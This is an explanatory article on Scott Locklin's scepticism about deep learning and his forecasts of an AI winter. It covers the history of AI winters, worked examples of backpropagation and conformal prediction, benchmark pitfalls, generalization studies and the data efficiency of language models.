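# Scott Locklin's critique of deep learning and forecasts of an AI winter

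## Who Scott Locklin is and what an AI winter means

Scott Locklin is a former physicist who works on quantitative problems and writes the blog *Locklin on science*. In posts on artificial intelligence (AI), Locklin argues that its promoters oversell neural networks, the family of programs behind most of today's AI, and that the excitement will end in disillusionment. This is usually called an AI winter, a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after unmet promises. The field has already had two AI winters.

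Locklin knows machine learning from practice. In *Neglected Machine Learning Ideas*, Locklin (2014) asks for better books on methods that the textbooks pass over, mentions having written programs that pick a signal out of very noisy data, and counts a computer's learning to win at backgammon among the field's "great triumphs". Dataconomy, which ran the article, printed Locklin's author note beneath it. In the note, Locklin lists earlier jobs (auto mechanic, campus policeman, factory hand, day laborer, cab driver) and claims to have a practical, working-class view of things because of them. Locklin also declares a "particular dislike" of self-appointed experts, bad science journalism, magical thinking presented as science, and popular frauds that would break the laws of thermodynamics, and means to expose all this to as much popular contempt as possible. Many of the people responsible appear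 on television and in important newspapers, which Locklin takes as evidence that they are liars and fools. Fame is poor evidence of that, since newspapers also quote people who turn out to be right, but the note gives a fair idea of Locklin's tone.

Locklin has treated quantum computing the same way. A quantum computer would use quantum mechanics to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary machine, including factoring the large numbers on which much of today's encryption rests. Locklin (2019) dismissed the field in *Quantum computing as a field is obvious bullshit*. In *Scott's Substack*, Locklin (2025) chose as the year's best quantum computing paper one in which Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus replicate the field's factoring records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. The replication is a joke, but if equipment like that can match the records, they are a very small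 achievement, and the field ought to have better results after decades of work.

Judging a field by its working results is sound up to a point, but someone who waits for the finished product will be late to notice progress toward it. Quantum computing is an example. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson urged a quick move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. In A_D_E_P_T's Hacker News thread on the post, the commenter Strilanc explained that factoring is a bad yardstick because the progress that currently matters is in fault tolerance (reliable computation on unreliable parts), which factoring records hardly reflect. Aaronson also told the host of The Quantum Insider's *Podcast with Scott Aaronson, Professor of Computer Science, UT Austin* (2026) that Gil Kalai, a mathematician who expects correlated noise to defeat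 such machines, has an ever narrower path to being proved right. Locklin applies much the same test to deep learning, where it has the same weakness.

### Neural networks, benchmarks and generalization

AI research has long had two schools. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the symbolists as writing knowledge down as rules that programs combined by logic, and the connectionists as building artificial neural networks inspired by biology. The symbolists' best-known commercial product was the expert system, a program of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned from rules written by human specialists. Connectionism led to deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers and has dominated AI since about 2012.

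A neural network consists of many units, or "neurons". Fried (2023) explains in *Notes on large language models* that each one does a simple calculation on its inputs and passes the result to the units it connects to. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them example by example.

A single unit is enough to show how. Suppose it has two inputs, 1 and 0.5, with weights 0.4 and −0.2, and simply adds up the weighted inputs. Its output is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the right answer for this example is 1, the output is 0.7 too low and the squared error is 0.49. Calculus gives the direction in which to change each weight so that the error shrinks. The rule is

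w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where w is a weight, E the error and η a small step size. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.54 and −0.13. The unit's output rises to 0.475, and the squared error falls to about 0.28. Training repeats this step over a great many examples.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights in successive layers, and their units also put each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Without that function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error by starting at the output and working back through the layers, multiplying as it goes. With a type of unit common in the 1980s and 1990s, each layer multiplies the correction by at most one quarter, leaving the weights aside, so after ten layers less than a millionth of it is left and the early layers barely learn. Researchers call this the vanishing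 gradient problem, and for a long time it made deep networks hard to train.

By 2012 researchers had units that do not shrink the correction so badly, graphics chips fast enough to train large networks, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet's annual recognition contest with an eight-layer network. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. In *Machines Who Learn*, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the method, blamed the preceding decades of disappointment on inadequate algorithms and computers. In his 2014 article, Locklin gives part of the credit to dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on memorized details.

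Most people now use "AI" to mean large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the prediction stage, the correct answer is whatever came next in the original text, so almost any text can be used for training.

ImageNet's contest was a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score and compare systems. Benchmarks also direct researchers' effort. When Brown and colleagues proposed a standard task for models of English in 1992, they hoped to "unleash a fury of competitive energy" (Liu reprints the passage in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*). Much of machine learning has since advanced by researchers trying to beat one another's scores.

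The value of a score depends on generalization, which is how well a trained system performs on cases unlike those it was trained on. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, from the late 2010s, gives the example of a machine that has learned from photographs of house cats and can recognize other house cats, but not a lion. Test pictures usually come from the same source as training pictures, so a high score shows that a network can handle new examples of a familiar kind, but not whether it can handle an unfamiliar kind.

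### Three meanings of "AI winter"

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of American AI, defines "winter" as "a period of decline, pessimism, and low funding". The reference article *AI winter* dates the first from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993. Large promises preceded both. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a New York Times report on the perceptron, an early neural network developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The perceptron was supposed to lead to machines that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and be conscious of their own existence, and later models were expected to translate speech instantly. None of this arrived on time. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks could not do; a single layer of units, for instance, cannot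 compute "one or the other but not both". In 1973 the Lighthill report, written for the British government, harshly criticized the whole field, and cuts followed. Enthusiasm returned with expert systems and the specialized computers built to run them, and governments paid for large programs, including Japan's Fifth Generation project. But expert systems were expensive to build and maintain and adapted badly to new circumstances, and the second winter began when customers understood this.

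Under Garvey's definition, an AI winter can mean that funding falls, research stalls or the public loses faith, and these need not happen together. Money for neural networks was hard to find throughout the 1970s, yet in those years Paul Werbos discovered backpropagation, the procedure on which deep learning still depends. The second winter was also mixed. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history in Communications of the ACM, grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. But there is no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. Loss of faith in the old approaches even made room for new ones. Two general meetings had once dominated the field, but by the time attendance had fully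 recovered in the early 2010s, researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks.

The dates of a winter also depend on the branch of AI. Work by John Hopfield, David Rumelhart and others revived neural networks, the ancestors of deep learning, in the mid-1980s, at about the time the field as a whole was heading into its second winter. That winter is an awkward precedent for a collapse of deep learning, because the technology that failed was a rival one, expert systems. It is a better precedent for what happens to budgets when a heavily promoted product disappoints its buyers.

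Anyone forecasting a new winter therefore needs to specify which of these events they predict. Funding is the easiest to check because people record the amounts. Public faith is harder to measure and can fall while investment rises. Even in good years, specialists disagree about whether research has stalled.

### The charges and the forecast

Sceptics like Locklin make five main criticisms of deep learning. The first is that its ideas are old, and that most of its success comes from faster computers and more data. The second is that its successes are narrow, limited to tasks with clear rules or easy scoring. The third is that networks generalize poorly when conditions differ from those in training. The fourth is that they need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. The fifth is that they are opaque, because people can't tell from the weights why a network gave an answer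 or how far to trust it.

Locklin's 2014 article touches on two of these points, more mildly than the later polemics do. On the age of the ideas, Locklin mentions "much work done in the 80s and 90s" on neural networks for data that unfold over time. Locklin describes deep learning as a bunch of ideas that have "no real unifying theme and aren't done yet", but says the same of the article's own list of favorite methods. On trust, Locklin complains that standard textbooks offer very little to anyone who wants to put error bars on a prediction. This criticism applies to machine learning in general, including neural networks.

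Locklin forecasts that the public and funders will eventually notice the gap between promise and performance, as they did in the 1970s and 1980s, and that funders will then withdraw their money. He drew the parallel in a 2019 essay on the Fifth Generation project, where he compared promising an intelligent talking computer in 1982 or 2019 to promising a web browser in 1492. Others were uneasy at about the same time. A January 2020 BBC report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?*, cited Bengio as saying that certain companies with an interest in doing so had somewhat overhyped AI's abilities during the 2010s. IEEE Spectrum also described another winter as possible, but found little sense of doom among researchers.

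The five charges alone do not establish the forecast. All five could be true of a technology that keeps earning money, because a narrow, data-hungry and opaque system may still do a job that somebody will pay for. The forecast also requires that buyers were paying for abilities the systems lack. Self-driving cars were the obvious candidate in the late 2010s. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told Popular Science that a launch in the early 2020s would require safety drivers' interventions to fall by more than 60 percent every year. If investors had priced in a launch on that schedule, poor generalization would cost them money directly. It would cost them much less where customers pay for something that already works.

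Critics of hype sometimes use the same argument against the claim that AI could destroy humanity. In his 2019 essay, Locklin mocks the notion that the AI programs of the 1980s were about to bring on a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence supposedly escapes human control. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, made the connection to deep learning explicit in a 2018 entry in the online notebook *Artificial Intelligence*, attributing the renewed vogue for the term "AI" to "absurd, apocalyptic myth-making" combined with real but limited advances in curve-fitting. But overselling today's systems does not settle what later ones will be able to do. Carlini argued in 2025, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, that nobody knows of a clear limit on large language models, and that forecasts in either direction should have wide margins of error because the approach might keep working or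 might hit something unexpectedly hard and fail. Mediocre systems are not necessarily safe either. In *Slopworld 2035*, a story and analysis, a writer who dismisses most AI doom scenarios imagines people handing control to systems dumber than themselves because they believed the hype.

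## Old ideas and neglected methods

Much of deep learning really is old. According to Galileo Unbound's *A Short History of Neural Networks*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their simplified model of the neuron in 1943, and in 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb described learning as adjusting the connections between neurons. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun was using a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, to read handwritten digits. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep learning researcher, writes in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that LeCun in 1989 would have found the design and training procedure of the 2012 ImageNet winner "extremely recognizable". Some ideas are newer, such as the transformer, which dates from 2017 and is the design behind nearly all large language models. Transformers still learn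 by backpropagation, but they let a network draw directly on every earlier word when it predicts the next one, whereas older designs passed a running summary from word to word.

The age of deep learning's ideas matters only if old ideas cannot produce new abilities, and sceptics often assume they cannot because they are old. In a magazine article from the late 2010s, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, one writer noted that all of deep learning rests on a technique from 1986 and wondered whether this was the end of a revolution rather than the beginning. The writer thought the recent progress was mostly engineering, "even tinkering", and gave the example of a program that captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. Locklin does not make this argument in his 2014 article.

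The record since 1989 is strong evidence that old methods were not exhausted. The 2012 network had nearly the same design as LeCun's, but it could sort photographs into a thousand categories, which LeCun's could not. Karpathy gives most of the credit to the engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to the services that made ImageNet possible. Google Image Search supplied the first rough labels, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk corrected them. In a 2021 interview that Liu reprints, Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, similarly thought that the changes to the algorithms were small and that computing power was probably the biggest factor. In 1981, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he heard Geoffrey Hinton talk about neural networks and built one from scratch with some friends. It learned the rule "one or the other but not both", but on harder problems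 their runs never converged, meaning the error never settled at a low value.

Such a failure proved little, because nobody could have learned from a few nights of computing whether the method worked. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, forty years bring twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase. At that rate, a training run that took one minute in 2021 would have taken about two years on a machine of the same price in 1981.

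Captioning programs have since become far better, still trained with backpropagation, and language models can write a working program from a request in plain English. Critics sometimes infer that language models' abilities must be limited because their training task, predicting the next piece of text, seems so simple. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that nobody knows which advanced abilities can or cannot arise from this training.

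A weaker version of the criticism is reasonable. If past progress came mostly from computing power and data, future progress depends on getting more of both, and it could slow down when they become too expensive. This concern doesn't depend on how old backpropagation is.

Sceptics, including Locklin in 2014, also complain that deep learning crowds out better tools. In June of that year PyImageSearch, a computer vision site, complained of a deep learning bandwagon and listed earlier ones, including perceptrons and the support vector machine, a 1990s method that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Neural networks had also spent years out of fashion. *Magna Alta Doctrina*, a history of their comeback, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin's 2017 summary of what people had believed in earlier decades: "they tried neural nets and none of it worked". This history shows that the field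 can overlook a good method for a long time, but not that it is overlooking any particular method now.

According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), deep learning led in computer vision but had no edge on most other problems, where almost all methods did about equally well. A company that bought a deep network for such a problem in 2019 may have wasted its money. In research, according to *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), reviewers can turn down a new idea because it lacks large benchmark results, which big laboratories have the staff to produce. But reviewers also reject ideas for lacking a strong theorem, so the obstacle is partly academic habit and would remain if deep learning disappeared.

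### Locklin's list of 2014

"Neglected Machine Learning Ideas" is the best place to test the complaint, because Locklin names the methods. The neglect is mainly in textbooks. Locklin writes that most of them collect popular techniques, including neural networks, without explaining what each is good for. Locklin takes encouragement from deep learning, because people write good treatments of it even though it lacks a unifying theme, so somebody could do the same for the subjects on the list. The remark about the missing theme was fair and remained so for years. In 2022 Willison drew attention to a discussion in which machine learning researchers agreed very little on why the best techniques work.

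There are eight subjects.

*Online learning* means training on each piece of data as it arrives, instead of on a finished collection. Locklin considers it hugely important for very large data sets and for data that unfold over time, but he could not think of any helpful book about it.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program with rewards. The backgammon program that Locklin admires used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate toward the next one. Suppose the program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, and then at 0.60 after the next move. With a step size of 0.1, it raises the first estimate by a tenth of the difference, to 0.51. Over many games, the final results come to influence the estimates for early positions. Locklin complains that specialists in robotics and control wrote most of the literature, and wrote it for each other.

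*Prediction by compression* uses file compression techniques to guess the next item in a sequence. Locklin traces the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and mentions Google's autocomplete as a primitive example.

*Time series* are measurements ordered by time, such as prices. Locklin warns that classical methods fail when the relationships in the data are nonlinear, and recommends neural networks, among other tools.

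*Conformal prediction* puts a range around a model's prediction, with a guaranteed rate of containing the true value under a stated assumption.

*Learning from very noisy data* had been studied separately by people working on speech, text and images, and Locklin wanted a general treatment.

*Feature engineering* is the work of turning raw data into quantities that a program can learn from. Locklin calls it "absolutely vital" and gives the example of tf-idf, a way of scoring the words in a document. A word's score is the number of times it occurs in the document, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. "The" occurs in every document, so log(N/n) is zero and its score is zero, while a rare technical term, which is a much better clue to the document's subject, scores high.

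Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without human labels, and semi-supervised learning uses a few labels. Locklin expected both to be useful for finding new features and noted that deep learning was related to them.

The list includes neural networks as tools for time series, and the backgammon program, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, was also a neural network, so this is hardly a list of rivals to them.

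### Conformal prediction, with numbers

Locklin doubted that any reader had heard of conformal prediction, which had a website and a book but no Wikipedia entry. The method estimates how far off a model might be when it predicts, for example, that a delivery will take 50 minutes.

A model's errors on the examples it learned from are a poor guide to its errors on new ones. Emmanuel Candes (2020), a statistician, explains in a set of slides that the errors on the learned examples are too small, especially for neural networks, because the model has already adjusted to them. The usual remedy, split conformal prediction, keeps some examples out of training.

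1. Train the model on the other data.
2. Let it predict each of the 99 held-out delivery times, and write down by how many minutes it misses.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. For 90 percent coverage, take the 90th smallest. If it is 12 minutes, the range for the new delivery is 50 ± 12, or 38 to 62 minutes.

The general rule, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give with a proof, is to take the error with rank

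k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of held-out errors, α the acceptable rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The reason for n + 1 is that the new delivery will have an error as well, which makes 100. If nothing sets the new case apart, its error is equally likely to come in any of the 100 places, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. The chance that the true time falls inside the range is therefore at least 90 percent. The rule also shows when there are too few data. A demand for 99.5 percent coverage gives a rank of 100, there are only 99 errors, and the only range that satisfies the guarantee is an infinite one.

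This argument holds even if the model is bad. A bad model makes large errors and gets a wide range, but the range still contains the true value as often as promised. The argument does require exchangeability, which *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines as meaning that any reordering of the data leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. The new case could then just as well have been one of the held-out ones.

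A snowstorm breaks this assumption. Suppose that 60 of the 99 errors were 6 minutes or less, and that snow doubles every error. The range of ± 12 minutes now covers only the deliveries that the model would have missed by at most 6 minutes in good weather, so coverage drops from 90 percent to about 60, and nothing in the calculation shows the drop. Data collected over time often change in this way. For data that are not exchangeable, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) derives a weaker guarantee of 1 − α − η, where η is a penalty that must stay small for the guarantee to be useful.

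The 90 percent is also an average over all cases. If nine deliveries in ten go to addresses in town and the range is right for 95 percent of those, it can be right for only 45 percent of the mountain addresses and still reach 90 percent overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no procedure can guarantee the rate for each kind of case without assuming something about the data.

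Locklin had asked what to do about error bars when training happens online, and called conformal prediction a step towards an answer. The original version of the method was designed for this setting. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes its developers as saying that if the examples come independently from the same distribution, successive predictions will be right at the chosen rate even as the data set grows. That assumption is doubtful for a financial time series.

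In 2016 Locklin devoted a post to conformal prediction, "Predicting with confidence: the best machine learning idea you never heard of". btbytes' *Conformal Prediction*, a page of reading notes, lists it as an introduction. The method soon became better known. In Posit's *Conformal inference with tidymodels*, a transcript of a 2023 talk, the speaker presents conformal tools for tidymodels, a popular set of R modeling packages, and admits to not having known the term about a year earlier. Raschka gives the method a chapter in a general book, *Machine Learning Q and AI*, which is what Locklin had wanted, and Cambridge University Press took on a full textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The method is still easy to miss. The blogger behind *Notes on Conformal Prediction and Testing* (2026) had only just found it after searching for such a method for a whole career.

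Locklin recognized early that conformal prediction was a good idea. But its success does little to support the complaint that deep learning crowds out other methods, because the two don't compete. According to *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, virtually any algorithm that predicts classes or numbers can be turned into a conformal predictor, so the method can put error bars on the predictions of a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

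### What became of the other seven

Prediction by compression did best, since it is what large language models do. If a model gives the next symbol in a text a probability p, a good coding scheme can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a symbol with probability 1/8 takes three, so better predictions make a smaller file. Training a language model means adjusting its weights to minimize the average of −log p over a huge amount of text, which is the same as minimizing the length of the compressed text.

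*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested language models as compressors of data other than text. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of ImageNet photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. These results are striking evidence that a network trained on text had learned patterns useful elsewhere. The method is impractical for saving disk space, because whoever unpacks the file also needs the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

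It is also less general than it looks. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) reports that FLAC beat the same approach in nearly every test. On 8-bit bird recordings, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold and the language model about fourfold. The clearest exception was a collection of spoken digits, which FLAC did not shrink at all and the model shrank 1.8-fold. Increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion weights hardly helped and often made compression worse. These results show limits to what training on text can do for sound, but they don't weaken the mathematical link between prediction and compression.

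Unsupervised learning also came back through next-word prediction, which needs no labels from people. Researchers now usually call this self-supervised learning. The older techniques whose neglect Locklin regretted, such as Kohonen's self-organizing maps, did not come back with it.

Reinforcement learning became a later stage of training language models. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as one in mathematics or coding, and training makes the steps that led to a correct answer more likely. Developers also use people's judgments of answers as rewards. Locklin had asked for reinforcement learning that was useful outside robotics, and language models are now the most prominent example.

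Feature engineering, by contrast, became less important, and it was the item on which Locklin most underestimated deep learning. Researchers in image recognition were already abandoning it when he called it vital. The 2012 ImageNet winner worked directly from pixels and learned its own features, including detectors for edges and patches of color. The runner-up relied on hand-made features of the kind Locklin lists and had a much higher error rate. Language models likewise learn a set of numbers for each word or word fragment, where an earlier program might have used tf-idf. Hand-made features are still useful for tables of business or medical records, where a specialist may know that the ratio of two columns matters and there are too few rows for a network to learn this.

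Locklin's views on time series and noisy data are harder to judge. He recommended recurrent networks for time series, and they were the leading method in speech and translation for a few years before transformers replaced them. But success with text is little evidence of how well a method will work on market data, most of which may be noise.

Online learning is the clearest example of a method that is still missing. Networks train on small batches of data, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it does not learn permanently from its conversations. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI, suspects that the reasons are more practical and economic than technical, and that the big companies would work harder on continual learning if their present approach began to yield less improvement.

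## Benchmarks, generalization, data and opacity

A benchmark score is a conditional probability. A network that scores 90 percent on a set of photographs has a 90 percent chance of being right about the next one, given that it comes from the same source. Locklin (2026), in *Conditional probability*, complains that physics courses barely teach the idea, and illustrates it with height. About 14 percent of American men are over six feet tall, but the figure is higher for men whose parents are both six feet tall. He applies the idea to quantum entanglement and the search for alien life, not to neural networks. It still helps explain the technical case against deep learning, because people who forget the condition attached to a score will expect too much of the system.

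### Benchmarks

Critics of benchmarks argue that a score can rise while the ability it is supposed to measure stays the same. Locklin makes a similar argument about medicine in his January 2026 post "Optimizing for old battles", objecting that doctors who prescribe drugs against LDL cholesterol are "controlling a number correlated with a risk, not the risk". Cholesterol is a poor example, since patients taking statins had fewer heart attacks in large trials, but the general worry is sound and applies to machine learning.

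Luck alone can raise a score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a system's true accuracy is 75 percent. Its measured score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. Now suppose a researcher tries twenty versions of the system, none better than the others, and publishes the best. If their errors are independent, the best of twenty will on average come out almost 1.9 standard deviations too high, at about 77.5 percent. The paper reports a gain of 2.5 points that will disappear on new questions.

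The researcher may then think of a reason why the winning version had to win. This is called HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) suggests that fierce competition had made deep learning prone to it. False gains also appear when researchers tune their own method carefully but run the older one with its default settings. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe a series of published improvements in language modeling that turned out to come from better tuning. With equal tuning, a design from 1997 beat its supposed successors. By 2019 there were enough such problems for a satirical guide, *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning*. Language models have since added another problem, because they train on much of the web, which may include the test questions.

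The best evidence for the charge came from research on pruning, which shrinks a trained network by deleting the connections that matter least. Researchers usually delete the smallest weights, train the rest a little more, and repeat. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers, which used 49 data sets and 132 network designs between them, so most results could not be compared. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. Matthew Hutson, reporting in Science that year in *Eye-catching advances in some AI fields are not real*, summarized the outcome as no clear evidence of improvement over ten years.

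The review confirmed that pruning a network by deleting its small weights can shrink it a good deal with little loss of accuracy. Nobody could tell whether a decade of cleverer methods had improved on that, because researchers lacked common benchmarks, not because they trusted benchmarks too much. The case is good evidence against the papers' claims of progress, but it also supports the use of standard tests.

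*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on interviews and an analysis of publications, describes how the field came to depend on such tests. Until the late 1980s, researchers mostly judged progress by peer review and theoretical agreement. When funding shrank in the second AI winter, the American government pushed the field toward tasks of military and commercial interest, with scores that officials could check. Newcomers could now see what counted as a contribution, and the field grew quickly. Koch and Peterson argue that it also became more conservative, since a new approach that starts out with lower scores finds it hard to attract support, and researchers converged on making the same kind of network larger. Benchmarks were partly a remedy for the unchecked promises that had led to the earlier winters, because they made it harder to claim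 success for a system that did not work, but people could also more easily mistake a higher score for the whole of progress.

A benchmark score can also be obtained fairly and still be weak evidence that a system is useful. In a December 2025 book review, Locklin approves of the criticism that Vaclav Smil, a historian of technology, made of the "AI hypewagon" in 2023. Locklin writes that progress that "actually changes how people live" has mostly been over for decades, and that people now get Twitter and longer-lasting phone batteries where they once got refrigeration.

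Willison discusses a 2025 trial of coding assistants that gives this view some support. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, took real tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent of their time. The trial was small, the developers knew their code unusually well, and coding agents have since improved so much that the slowdown is no guide to the tools of 2026. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to last as a problem, because much of what people say about the value of AI at work is based on the same kind of impression.

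### Generalization

Researchers had used ImageNet's test pictures for years, and many suspected that they had gradually fitted their networks to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from Flickr and having Mechanical Turk workers confirm the labels. Existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, and one of the best fell from 82.9 percent to 72.2 percent.

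The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Those that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If researchers had only fitted their networks to the old pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most. The result is therefore evidence against the charge that benchmark gains were fake. It seemed to support a different charge, that networks are fragile, since a tiny change in how people chose the pictures had lowered accuracy by as much as several years of work had raised it.

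Part of the drop was later traced to noise in how the new pictures were matched to the old ones. Recht and colleagues had tried to match their difficulty by asking several workers whether each picture showed, say, a bulldog, and using the share who agreed. With only a few workers per picture, that share is partly luck. A picture that 70 percent of people would accept may get eight votes out of ten. The pool of new candidates contained more doubtful pictures than the old test set did, so a new picture with eight votes was more likely to be a doubtful one that had been lucky. Engstrom, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, and the average loss of accuracy on new pictures of the same kind shrank from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

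Robots face larger changes than that, and they have done worse. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) describes the robots of the time as "still brittle in the face of the unexpected" and able to do only a few tasks in a very narrow range of conditions. The paper calls it an open secret that most autonomous robots relied heavily on human supervision. Most of these problems remained four years later. In *Unresolved Software Challenges in Robotics in 2025*, Dahlen (2025) reports from a symposium at Stanford that robots still behaved unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their training and could not reliably detect their own failures in real time. A robot's mistake is harder to correct than a chatbot's bad answer because it may already have caused physical damage.

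The record for language models is very different. Phan and colleagues (January 2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, and the best model they tested got 8 percent of the full set right. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The comparison is not perfectly fair. Phan and colleagues had excluded questions that the models of the day could answer, which lowered the first scores, and tools such as web search help. Many of the questions have also been public since early 2025, so later models may have seen some of them in training. Only a great deal of exposure to the questions could explain a rise of 66 points, but nobody can say exactly how much of the rise is new ability.

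Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty, since there is no answer to leak. One that was settled in 2026 is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns walks along the edges of a polyhedron. On a cube, which has six sides, getting from one corner to another never takes more than three edges. The conjecture was that even in very high dimensions, the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed power of the number of sides. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof on November 24, and that it passed the proof checker Lean. The disproof shows that whatever power one picks, some polyhedron needs a longer walk. This matters in practice because the simplex method, a standard way of planning factory schedules and airline routes, works by walking along such edges, and no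 rule for choosing the next edge can guarantee a short walk in every case.

A critic who holds that neural networks can only repeat variations of their training examples has to account for this proof. Calling it a recombination of known techniques does not distinguish it from most human proofs. A stronger reply is that mathematics suits these systems unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and the model can try again until it passes. Success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to work where nobody can easily check the answer.

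Easy questions show the weakness better than hard ones. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) made *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

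If a model always failed the same few questions and always passed the rest, repeating the questions would leave its score at about 97 percent. If its errors were random, it would answer a question correctly five times in a row with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent. Since the scores dropped, many of the errors must fall on questions that the models usually answer correctly. This may be worse for users than consistent failures on certain questions, which they could learn to avoid. Misread pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

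The charge, as made in 2019, was roughly right about image recognition, though somewhat exaggerated. It still describes robots well. The claim that networks cannot deal with anything new is no longer tenable, but a model that can settle a famous conjecture may still misread a simple diagram one time in thirty.

### Data

A child learns what a giraffe is from one or two pictures, whereas a network of the 2010s needed hundreds. Locklin did not press this point in his 2014 article, but his interest there in methods that need few labels suggests he was aware of the problem. Sceptics usually infer that networks learn in an inferior way and will be of little use where examples are scarce.

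The initial training of a large language model uses far more text than a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a child has met fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that its largest model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child has met. The comparison overstates the child's efficiency a little, because children also learn from seeing and touching things and start with a brain shaped by evolution, but the model still learns less efficiently from text after any reasonable allowance for these advantages.

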